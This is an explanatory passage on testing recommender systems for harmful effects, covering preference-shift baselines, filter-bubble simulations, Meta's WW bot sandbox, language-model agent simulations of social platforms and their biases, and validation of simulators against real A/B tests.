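The company must then decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good preferences. They name a few "safe" shifts that they consider unlikely to cause much trouble, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe baseline is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by the change that would occur if the recommender chose items at random. The distance from a baseline is the difference between two valuations of the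 same items:

distance = value under the preferences the recommender produced − value under the safe preferences

If someone values their current feed at 7 but would have valued it at 2 with their initial preferences, the distance is 5. A large distance is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, because the change could still be good for the user. The company can also use the two baselines in training, by rewarding the recommender for items that the user values now and items they would have valued under each safe baseline. This penalises shifts away from both baselines.

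Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. They compared recommenders trained for immediate and for long-run engagement, with and without the penalty. The first results come from training on the simulated users' true behaviour:

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
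|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-run training produced the highest engagement and a feed that users would have slightly disliked given their initial preferences. Training for immediate engagement shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift under long-run training but reduced engagement by 30%, a large loss for a company that rejects changes over much smaller ones. The penalised recommender's high sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to increase that sum. It shows that the penalty worked as its designers intended, but not that users were better off.

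A company would have to rely on the learned user model instead of the true preferences. When the researchers trained and scored the long-run recommenders with that model, it ranked them correctly but overestimated the worse one, the unpenalised version. It estimated that version's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and its value for natural preferences at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. A guardrail that required the value for natural preferences to stay above zero would have passed this recommender. On this evidence, the method is better for comparing two versions than for certifying one as safe.

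The simulated world was also simple, and the researchers deliberately chose one that long-run training could exploit. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users behaved more predictably in some directions than in others. The researchers note that not every real system will have that property. Real preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the content of a feed, so learning how they change could take far more data, and of more varied kinds. As with off-policy evaluation, the logs also contain no data on posts that the old recommender never showed.

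Both baselines have problems too. Keeping people's initial preferences fixed would count a newly acquired love of jazz as damage. It would also treat any harm the previous recommender had done as part of the user's own taste. A random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains most of, so it is not neutral either. The researchers accept that their approach will penalise some harmless recommenders, and they present the baselines as a first attempt.

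### Do simulations build in their conclusions?

Choices about measurement can determine a simulation's result as much as assumptions about users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. In two, the recommender caused the narrowing. In the other two, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, users' own behaviour caused it, and recommendations changed its speed or even prevented it.

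The four studies differed in so many ways that Winecoff and colleagues could not trace the disagreement to a single assumption. Some studies measured whether each person's choices became narrower, and others measured whether different people's choices became more alike. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If people who each read one of a hundred local newspapers all switch to the same ten national sites, each person reads more widely than before, but their choices become more alike.

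Changing one line of code among hundreds can reverse a simulation's finding. Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. When Winecoff and colleagues reproduced the study, they first paired users by their true preferences, which is also reasonable. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but two of the main algorithms made them less alike under the new one. The team needed months to reproduce this study and one other, although both papers described their methods in detail.

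Measuring only at the end of a simulation can also mislead. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, a music service, with monthly retraining. They varied how often users followed recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. On Last.fm, variety fell month after month in every group, but the heaviest followers of recommendations still had the most varied listening at the end. Comparing the groups only at that point would suggest that recommendations broaden taste.

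Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop. Their design suggests another cause, because they report the decline at every level of reliance they tested, including zero. At zero, users never followed a recommendation, so recommendations could not have narrowed their choices. When these users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were already popular or that they had consumed before. This way of generating options could produce much of the decline even without a recommender.

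Defenders of simulation reply that most of this work tests mechanisms and does not try to forecast. Winecoff and colleagues, who both criticise and use simulation, cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. It hardly resembles a real city, but it showed that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a population. Chaney and colleagues' simulation similarly shows that behaviour can converge even when nobody's tastes change. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues say that this result describes a model, not a real platform. They add that studies of real platforms are also limited, because users and recommenders evolve together over years and a snapshot cannot separate cause from effect.

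This reply is convincing for research, but a company deciding on a launch needs a forecast. Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation that provided one. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated it with measurements from the bay. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do severe ecological damage. A recommender simulation needs the same kind of calibration, and a check against real outcomes, before it can support a similar decision. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which introduced RecLab, warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee the same in the real world, although simulations can catch many problems that would otherwise appear only after launch.

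Simulations can still inform a decision when the key assumption is uncertain. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) recommends running them under many plausible assumptions and plotting how the result changes. If it barely changes, the exact assumption matters little; otherwise, researchers know what they need to measure.

In the loop worked by hand, suppose the company will not accept a preference above 0.75 within 50 rounds. The user's preference exceeds this limit only if r is greater than about 0.04. If the company instead uses a formula that shows each topic in proportion to the user's preference (s = p), the preference never exceeds the limit, whatever the value of r. The company can therefore prefer the second formula on this measure without knowing r. To launch the first, it would need evidence that r is well below 0.04 among its real users, including those whom a feed influences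 most easily.

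## Simulating platforms with bots and language-model agents

The users in equation-based simulators respond to a few numbers per post, so they react the same way to an insult and a polite objection unless the programmer has given the two different values. These simulators also simplify the platform. Two kinds of sandbox (isolated environments where changes can run without reaching real users) each remove one of these limits. A company can run bots on its platform's real code. Outside researchers, who lack that code, can build a model platform and fill it with language-model agents that read and write posts.

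### Facebook's WW system

WW is a scaled-down version of Facebook whose only users are bots. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request goes through the same back-end software as one from a real user. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, call this "platform realism" and distinguish it from "end user realism", which is how closely the bots behave like people. WW always has platform realism, but only some tests also need end user realism.

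The simplest bots pick actions at random from a list, and others follow rules that engineers write. The most elaborate use reinforcement learning. To study scams, for example, Facebook trained one bot as a scammer and rewarded it for finding suitable victims. The potential victims were simpler bots with fixed rules.

A layer of software called the mechanism limits what each bot can see and do, and the platform's privacy rules help keep bots away from real users. Read-only bots may use real data, since they cannot change it. Bots that post or send messages generally need an artificial social network. Facebook also has to keep the bots' activity out of its business statistics and stop them from degrading the real service by using too much computing power.

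Engineers can use the mechanism to imitate a new feature without changing the platform's code, then compare two communities of bots as in an A/B test. In the scam example, a program searches for settings that make it harder for scammers to find victims but barely affect ordinary users. Such settings could work even if Facebook could not recognise scammers.

Published uses of these simulations mostly concern rule-breaking, privacy and reliability. Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) describes bots that try to buy guns or drugs, so that engineers can look for gaps in the safeguards. Other bots try to open each other's private photos. If one succeeds after a code change that was not supposed to affect privacy, the change has a bug. Ahlgren and colleagues also looked for "social bugs", which appear only when users interact, and estimated that these made up as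 much as 25% of the most damaging faults on the live platform. Some were easy to detect on Messenger by having bots message each other regularly and watching for a drop in the number of messages.

Meta described the project as research-only in 2020, but two years later it was using WW for routine testing. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the system for reporting harmful posts. One bot posts something, a second reports it and a third plays the human reviewer. The test passes if the platform then takes the same action as in a similar real case, such as deleting the post. From 3 million records of past cases, the team produced 39 reliable tests. These can show that a code change has broken the reporting system, but their expected results are correct only if the original reviewers were right.

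Meta also built a permanent population of bots called the Test Universe, which employees can enter by taking over a bot's account. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had 82,177 test users in August 2023 and that over 21,000 employees had used it. The bots post, comment and make friends every day, so their accounts build up a history. In a separate experiment with automated testing, accounts with a history exposed 560 crashes across ten versions of Meta's apps, while empty accounts exposed 260. An empty account has no old messages to open or groups to visit, so much of the software never runs.

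Ahlgren and colleagues report no test of feed ranking, and the later uses described here concern crashes and the handling of reports. Meta may have run ranking tests without publishing them. In principle, engineers could raise the weight on comments for one community of bots and compare it with another. Running the platform's real code would show exactly which posts moved up the feed. But the number of angry replies would depend on how the bots respond to provocation, and a realistic platform does not make those responses realistic. A bot that sends messages at random can reveal a broken messaging system, but not whether political debate would become coarser. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a later paper on WW, treats measurement as a central research problem because it affects how a company can use a simulation's results in its decisions.

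### How a population of language-model agents works

Language-model agents can react to the wording of a post as well as the position it takes. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents read a post in favour of remote work. The agents disagreed with the post, but they moved an average of 0.23 towards its author's position on an opinion scale from −1 to +1. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anyone who thought otherwise wasn't paying attention, the average movement fell to 0.06. An ordinary numerical model would have given the two posts the same effect, because they take the same position.

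OASIS, a simulator released in 2024, applies this idea to up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. It includes a recommender and follow links that change as the agents interact. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) has only 1,000 agents but the same basic ingredients: a profile, a memory, a feed, a choice of actions and an update.

The profile is a short description of the user that goes into the model's instructions, or prompt. PolicySim infers it from a real person's posts and account data. It covers the person's likely role in life, interests, writing style and habits, such as how often they reply.

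The memory is also text. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program has to store what happened and put the relevant parts into the next prompt. After an agent reads a post, the model writes a brief note of what that user would remember. The program later picks notes by their age and by how closely they resemble the current post:

chance of recall ∝ e^(−λ × age) × similarity

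PolicySim sets λ to 1, so a two-round-old note is about 14% as likely to be recalled as an equally relevant new one. A note from ten rounds ago is almost never recalled, so old conflicts would soon stop affecting how an agent behaves.

The feed combines posts from accounts the agent follows, posts similar to its past activity, and headlines that every agent sees. The program prompts the model with the agent's feed, profile and memory to generate its next actions. The agent can post, repost, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing, and it can take several actions in one round.

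Finally, the program updates the social network and the agents' opinions. In PolicySim, a language model reads each agent's activity and classifies its stance on a topic as −1, 0 or +1. To smooth out errors, the program blends this with the earlier score:

new stance = 0.8 × old stance + 0.2 × latest classification

A neutral agent that the model classifies as a supporter in every round would reach 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.67 after five. Researchers who use language-model agents still have to choose settings like these, and the pace of forgetting and opinion change depends on them, much as the drift in a simple preference loop depends on r.

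### Six interventions on a minimal platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used 500 language-model agents to test six proposals for making social media less divisive. They based each agent on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and gave it that person's age, gender, income, education, religion, party and political views. A language model then added an occupation and hobbies to make a short biography.

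At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked an agent at random, and a language model chose whether the agent would write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Five of the ten posts in the agent's feed came from accounts it followed. The other five came from accounts it didn't follow, with a preference for posts that already had many reposts. The researchers ran each version of the platform five times.

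Three problems appeared in the standard version. About 92% of follow links were between agents on the same political side. The most popular 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan agents also attracted slightly more followers, although the correlation was only 0.11 on average and close to zero in one of the five runs.

The six interventions had mixed results. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same number of followers, to 1, where one user has them all.

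| Intervention | Main effect | What became worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in chronological order | Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Most-followed user had 132 followers instead of 203 | Nothing clear |
| Favour posts from the other political side | Very little change | Nothing clear |
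| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Partisan advantage shrank, and same-side links fell to about 87% | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide counts of followers and reposts | Agents followed and reposted more, but the network's structure barely changed | Nothing clear |
| Hide biographies | Agents followed others less often | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

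Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when a chronological feed surrounds them with ordinary ones, but they did not test this. The empathy-and-reasoning feed, a type of bridging algorithm, had a different side effect because it kept showing the same few high-scoring posts. The chronological feed would have scored better in a test that measured only inequality, and the bridging algorithm would have scored better in one that measured only partisan advantage.

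The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, because people repost what provokes them and then follow the accounts they discover through reposts. Their results support this better for political separation than for unequal attention. The standard version of the model did use a simple ranking rule, in which popularity influenced half of each feed. When the researchers removed that influence, the political separation remained but followers became much less concentrated, so the rule was responsible for much of the inequality in this model.

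The researchers made the interventions stronger than a real company would accept, so they treat the effects as upper limits. This is valid only if the agents respond at least as strongly as people do. The base version produced similar patterns with two other language models. They did not measure whether users would enjoy the altered feeds or whether anyone's attitudes changed.

### Training a recommender inside the simulation

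PolicySim uses simulation to improve a recommender as well as to test it. Huang and colleagues first trained a small language model on the behaviour of real Twitter users, instead of relying on prompts alone. The trained agents predicted which kind of action a real user took, such as posting or reposting, with about 66% accuracy, compared with 61% for the same model without this training and 36% for random choice. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points or more.

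The researchers then simulated a debate on US anti-abortion laws after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Their recommender tried different pairings of users and posts, and learned from a reward for each reaction:

reward = (difference in stance ÷ 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

The reward is highest when people on opposite sides interact without hostility. A reaction with a toxicity score of 0.25 or more earns nothing.

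| Measure | Original recommender | Trained recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of interactions between opposing sides | 4% | 56% |
| Average toxicity | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Average stance, from −1 to +1 | 0.014 | 0.376 |
| Spread of stances (standard deviation) | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The recommender achieved both its goals, but the average opinion also moved from neutral to moderate support for anti-abortion laws, which was not part of the reward. Huang and colleagues present the result as a success and interpret the spread of stances as having fallen, although it rose slightly. A guardrail metric on average stance would have caught the shift in opinion. On a real platform, a shift of this size on a contested political issue would be a serious unintended effect.

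In a second experiment, 20% of agents began by posting a false claim about gun registration. The measure of the claim's spread reached 40% with the original settings and 24% with a policy that learned whose posts to show less often. The researchers give no margins of error for either experiment, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The trained policies may also exploit habits of the simulated users that real people lack.

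### Comparing a new kind of recommender with an older one

These simulations can also compare designs that companies are only starting to adopt. An ordinary recommender gives every item its own ID and scores it directly. A generative recommender instead describes each item by a short series of codes, from broad to specific, and produces the codes one at a time, much as a language model produces words. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this design narrows people's recommendations over time.

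The researchers used Amazon data on office products, with 4,905 agents, and toys, with 19,412. Each agent had a profile based on a real customer's purchases. In every cycle, each agent picked one of five recommendations, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. They repeated this 15 times with two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, and two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec.

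One measure was the overlap between different users' lists, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of five with one item in common have an overlap of 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11. The last two columns show how unequally the recommenders distributed exposure among toys, again on the Gini scale.

| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Inequality at the start, toys | Inequality at the end, toys |
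|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office-products results support this, and the range of product categories also tended to shrink more slowly under the generative models. In the toy results, however, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems, and both generative recommenders gave a few toys most of the exposure from the first cycle. Mamba4Rec might be the best of them for a small toy maker, even though its recommendations lost variety quickly at first.

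The codes also showed narrowing that can be hard to see in lists of products. On office products, the ten most common broad codes accounted for 27.0% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. TIGER was still varying the details of its recommendations, but within a shrinking number of broad groups. A company could monitor these codes for early signs of narrowing.

The agents had to choose one of the five items each time. They could not leave the site or look for something else, either of which would have weakened the feedback loop. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the agents to real users' responses, so they present the results as comparisons between recommenders, not as estimates of how much real customers' choices would narrow.

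### Recommendations and polarization

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared two ways of making recommendations. One added permanent links between users, like a "people you may know" feature. The other showed each post to four extra people without linking them to its author. For both, they selected users either by shared connections or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

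The simulation had 100 agents who discussed remote work for 200 steps. At each step, one agent wrote a post, and a language model decided how each recipient's opinion changed. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which would be 1 if half the agents were at −1 and half at +1. Without recommendations, polarization averaged 0.64 at the end. All four kinds of recommendation raised it by a statistically significant amount, from 0.05 to 0.12. Showing posts to extra people with similar opinions had the largest effect.

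Much of these increases may come from how much contact agents had rather than who they had it with. Each agent started with about five connections, so showing each post to four extra readers nearly doubled total views. When the researchers stopped each simulation after the same number of views, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. A comparison with randomly chosen extra readers would have helped separate the effect of similarity from the effect of reaching beyond one's own connections.

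The design leaves out much of what happens on a platform. Agents had no memory of earlier posts, could not reply or repost, and always read what the recommender showed them. Even without recommendations, their opinions on working from home reached an average distance from neutral of 0.80 out of a possible 1. This suggests that the agents were unusually ready to take extreme positions, or that the starting conditions and rules pushed them toward such positions.

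### A tool for regulators and auditors

Most simulators are hard to use without technical training, and companies build them mainly to improve their own products. In *ARTAI*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a simulator for regulators, outside auditors and researchers, designed with the EU's Digital Services Act in mind. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society.

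An auditor would start by defining groups of artificial users. Two groups might have the same interests, except that one had watched slightly more videos about dieting. The auditor would run both groups through a recommender many times, classify the recommended videos by subject and report how the mix changed for each group. A growing share of dieting videos could reveal a risk before it harmed anyone.

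ARTAI uses explicit models of user choice, such as a rule that people usually pick items near the top of the list. It draws on a public dataset of short videos to create its artificial users. The 2024 paper describes a prototype and reports no results. Auditing a real platform would also require access to its recommender or an accurate copy.

### Distortions in the agents

Language-model agents write plausible posts, which can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. The agents' choices have several known biases, some of which could change the test result for a recommender.

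One bias is a tendency to agree. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters often prefer answers that match their own views. An agent playing a stubborn opponent may therefore give way too easily, so a simulated argument ends in agreement when a real one would have become a feud. In the remote-work experiment, agents moved towards an opposing author in 53% of cases after a single polite post. The bias is not uniform, however. In a broader set of tests on three models, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that between 27% and 40% of agents moved further towards their own side after reading an opposing message.

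Agents also vary less than people. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that language models favour words that were common in their training data, so simulated answers converge on the most common options. Suppose 90% of a certain type of user would ignore a provocative post and 10% would reply with abuse. If the model always gives the most likely response, every such agent ignores the post and the abuse disappears from the simulation. Yang and colleagues used this kind of setting, so their model gave the same answer whenever it received the same prompt. Losing this variation is a particular problem for safety tests, because many harms affect or come from a small minority.

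The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the recommender under test. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues described their most stubborn agents as "very set in your view and rarely change it", but these agents still changed their opinion in 33% to 51% of interactions, depending on the model. Although they were more stubborn than other agents, the size of this difference depended on how each model responded to the phrase, not on data about people. Averaged over all combinations of opinions, one model also moved agents by 0.029 towards the negative side per interaction, and another moved them by 0.022 towards the positive side. Over many interactions, this drift from the models themselves could be as large as the effect of a recommender.

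Language models that simulate users often favour certain positions in a list, whatever the items are. People also tend to choose items near the top, so some effect of order is realistic, but a model's preference may be stronger or favour a different position. If the model always chooses the first item, the recommender is trained on its own top choices, and its recommendations narrow for a reason unrelated to anyone's tastes. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the list and running the simulation again.

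Testers can also reword the prompts and switch to another language model. If these changes alter which of two rankings performs better, the simulation cannot support a launch decision. Agreement across all versions is more reassuring, but it does not rule out a bias that the models share. If every model underestimates how often people answer insults with insults, every simulation will make a ranking that promotes insults look better than it is, and only data from real users can expose the error.

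## Checking a simulator against real outcomes

A company runs a simulator to predict how people would respond to a change, so the most relevant check is to compare its predictions with how real people responded to such a change. Most published simulators are supported by weaker evidence, such as the resemblance of their agents' posts to human writing.

### Four levels of evidence

Believable behaviour is the weakest evidence that a simulator matches reality. A person or another language model looks at what the agents wrote or did and judges whether a human could have done it. ContextSim, a simulator from Woven by Toyota, gives each agent a daily schedule so that it looks for recommendations at a plausible time and for a plausible reason. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o rated ContextSim's film recommendation sessions 4.60 out of 5 for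 human-likeness, compared with 3.01 for an older simulator. A high score does not show that the agents would react to a new ranking as people do.

Matching distributions, which means that the agents do various things about as often as real people, is stronger evidence. In real film data, the click-through rate was 0.11 in the morning and 0.35 in the evening. ContextSim's rates were 0.16 and 0.37, while two older simulators had 0.25 at every time of day. But a simulator can match present behaviour and still wrongly predict the effect of a change. Suppose people comment on 2% of the posts they see under the old ranking and 3% under the new one. A simulator whose agents comment on a random 2% of posts matches the first figure exactly but predicts that the new ranking will have no effect on commenting.

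A more direct test is to check whether the simulator reproduces the results of past experiments. Researchers run the old and new versions of the recommender system in the simulator and compare the difference between them with the difference found in a real experiment. A match is weaker evidence if the developers already knew the result, because they can adjust the simulator until it matches. The language model's training data may also have included the published result, a problem known as data leakage.

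Correct advance predictions avoid both problems. The developers stop changing the simulator, record its predictions, and only then run the experiment on people. One correct prediction could be luck, so this level requires a series of predictions.

### How researchers validate their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Subjective assessment includes judgements by experts, paid raters or language models, and informal comparisons with familiar patterns such as echo chambers. Some researchers asked a language model to assess the plausibility of its own output. Roughly half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence,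 which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older simulations. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader could change some of the counts slightly.

Most of the papers also drew their conclusions from a single run, although language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Cost is one reason for not repeating runs. At June 2025 prices, a small simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Running it 1,000 times to cover different settings would cost about $5,000 or $100,000.

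Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. For a simulator meant to test ranking algorithms, a realistic writing style is weak evidence of validity. It is better to compare how often agents share posts, how they respond to what they see and whom they follow with the behavior of real users. This comparison can expose errors that a believability test misses. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed agents' later reactions more strongly than they sway people's. Such agents could lead a simulator to overstate how much extra popularity a post gains from a small boost in ranking.

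Researchers are producing simulations faster than they are developing standards for checking them. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31 returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises researchers for presenting a few selected transcripts as proof of realism, and warns that readers may then mistake a generator of plausible text for a model of cause and effect. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) likewise favours comparing what agents do with what real users did over asking raters whether the agents seem plausible.

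Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, but they value language-model agents because researchers no longer have to write a rule for every social tendency. They would require modest evidence for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that evaluates a policy or a platform change. A simulation used to decide whether to launch a recommender belongs in the last group. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) calls for shared benchmarks and open data before anyone relies on simulators in high-stakes fields. Larooij and Törnberg are less hopeful about shared frameworks because researchers largely ignored similar proposals for older simulations. They suggest that agents may be most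 useful for exploring ideas at an early stage.

### Fifty-five past A/B tests

The Woven by Toyota team has compared two of its simulators with real A/B tests. The earlier one is AlignUSER (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). The team first trains a language model to predict which page will follow each action, such as a click or a search. They then show the model what a real person did, have it consider alternatives, and train it to explain why the real choice fits that person better.

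The team tested both AlignUSER and ContextSim against 55 past A/B tests from a large food recommendation platform. Each A/B test compared several recommendation strategies, and the main outcome was the average number of pages people visited. The researchers ran each strategy in the simulator and calculated the Spearman correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which is 1 if the simulator ranks the outcomes in exactly the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the real one.

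In separate comparisons, AlignUSER+ (an enhanced version of AlignUSER) and ContextSim each had a significantly higher correlation than the older simulators. These results show which simulator was best in each comparison, but not whether its ranking was accurate enough to decide a launch. The team that ran the checks on private data also built both systems.

The team also used ContextSim to choose settings for a real recommender, which is closer to an advance prediction. After deployment, people viewed 58.9% of recommended items, compared with 52.1% under the original settings and 53.5% under settings chosen with an ordinary offline accuracy measure. Average satisfaction was 4.24, compared with 3.82 and 3.86. The results table has no margins of error. If the settings ran at different times instead of among randomly assigned users, some of the gain could come from the season or the items on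 offer. The result supports using the simulator to pick promising settings, but the team does not report forecasts of the size of each gain.

### One ranking change on a shopping platform

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a real effect each simulator recovers. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 64,729 sessions by 11,010 users of one of Asia's largest shopping platforms. It scores simulators at five levels, from whether their actions are valid to whether their sessions end in purchases as often as real ones.

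A separate test used a production A/B test of one ranking change. Zhao and colleagues assigned 5,000 simulated users to each version and measured the change in click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the platform showed an item. They then calculated:

effect ratio = simulated change ÷ real change

A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative ratio would mean that the simulator got the direction wrong.

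| Simulator | Effect ratio |
|---|---|
| OPTD, the benchmark team's own simulator | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model without special training | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol, without special training | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna, without special training | 2.154 |

OPTD came closest, but it still missed 29% of the effect even though it had learned from the same platform's data. The two much more capable GPT-6 models overreacted to the change. The researchers conclude that general ability does not by itself make a model respond to rankings as people do.

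Errors of this size could reverse a safety decision. Suppose a company will not launch a change that raises the share of users reporting bullying by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the change really raises it by 1 point. A simulator with a ratio of 0.71 would predict a rise of 0.71 points, and the company would reject the change. With a ratio of 0.02, the simulator would predict a rise of 0.02 points, and the company would launch it. With a ratio of 1.58, the simulator would predict a rise of 0.24 points for a change whose real effect was 0.15, and the company would wrongly reject it. The company could correct for a known ratio by dividing by it, but only if the ratio were about the same for every change, which cannot be established from one experiment.

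Weaker kinds of evidence, such as human ratings and click rates, predicted the effect ratio poorly. Raters who compared Customer-R1's sessions with real ones could not decide which was artificial in 47% of pairs, yet the simulator recovered only 19% of the effect. In single sessions, Customer-R1 also came much closer than STA to people's real click rate (an error of 0.023 against 0.108), but STA recovered more of the effect. STA had the smaller error in sessions that covered several visits, so which simulator looked better depended on the distribution being matched.

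### Why the verdicts on AlignUSER differ

AlignUSER did well on the food platform but recovered only 2% of the effect on the shopping platform. These results could both be correct, because the first is a rank correlation, which ignores the size of differences, and the second measures size. Suppose three strategies lead people to visit 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0 pages, and a simulator predicts 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02. The order is right, so the correlation is 1, but the effect ratio is 0.02. Such a simulator could help a company choose the most engaging strategy, but it could not predict whether a harm would stay below a limit.

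The correlation could also be high partly because the 55 tests differed from one another. If some tests involved keen users who visited many pages whatever the strategy, a simulator could rank the tests roughly correctly by recognising those users, without predicting the effect of a strategy.

The versions of AlignUSER differed too. Its developers used a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it on a model with 2 billion, so that all the specialised simulators they compared had the same base model. This makes the comparison of methods fair but may understate how well the original would perform. They also tested the basic version rather than AlignUSER+, which has a more elaborate memory and an extra reasoning step, and which had the best result on the food platform.

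The shopping result also rests on less evidence than the food result. It comes from one ranking change and was reported without a margin of error, while the food result covers 55 tests. In each study, the developers' own newest system ranked first. An independent team could settle much of the disagreement by running the original AlignUSER+ on many experiments from both platforms and reporting the effect ratio for each.

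### A simulation of news interventions

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues compared a simulated intervention with a human field study. They wanted to know how a platform could get people to engage more with verified news. They ran 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents for 20 steps. At each step, every agent saw a feed of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow.

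| Feed | News engagements per agent per step | News share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added and moved near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

The benchmark was a 2024 field study by Yu and colleagues, who nudged YouTube's algorithm into showing people more news. The field study measured which videos people watched, while the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows. Li and colleagues treat both as signs of attention to news. To compare the two, they divided the rise in the news share of people's activity by the rise in the news share of the feed.

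| Study | Rise in the feed (percentage points) | Rise in activity (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube field study | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Simulation, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The similarity between the ratios is weak evidence for the simulator because this is an easy test. If agents picked posts at random without reading them, the news share of their activity would rise exactly as fast as the news share of the feed, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio for real viewers was 1.36. For simulated viewers, it was 1.33 with two added posts but only 1.11 with four, which is closer to random choice than to human behaviour.

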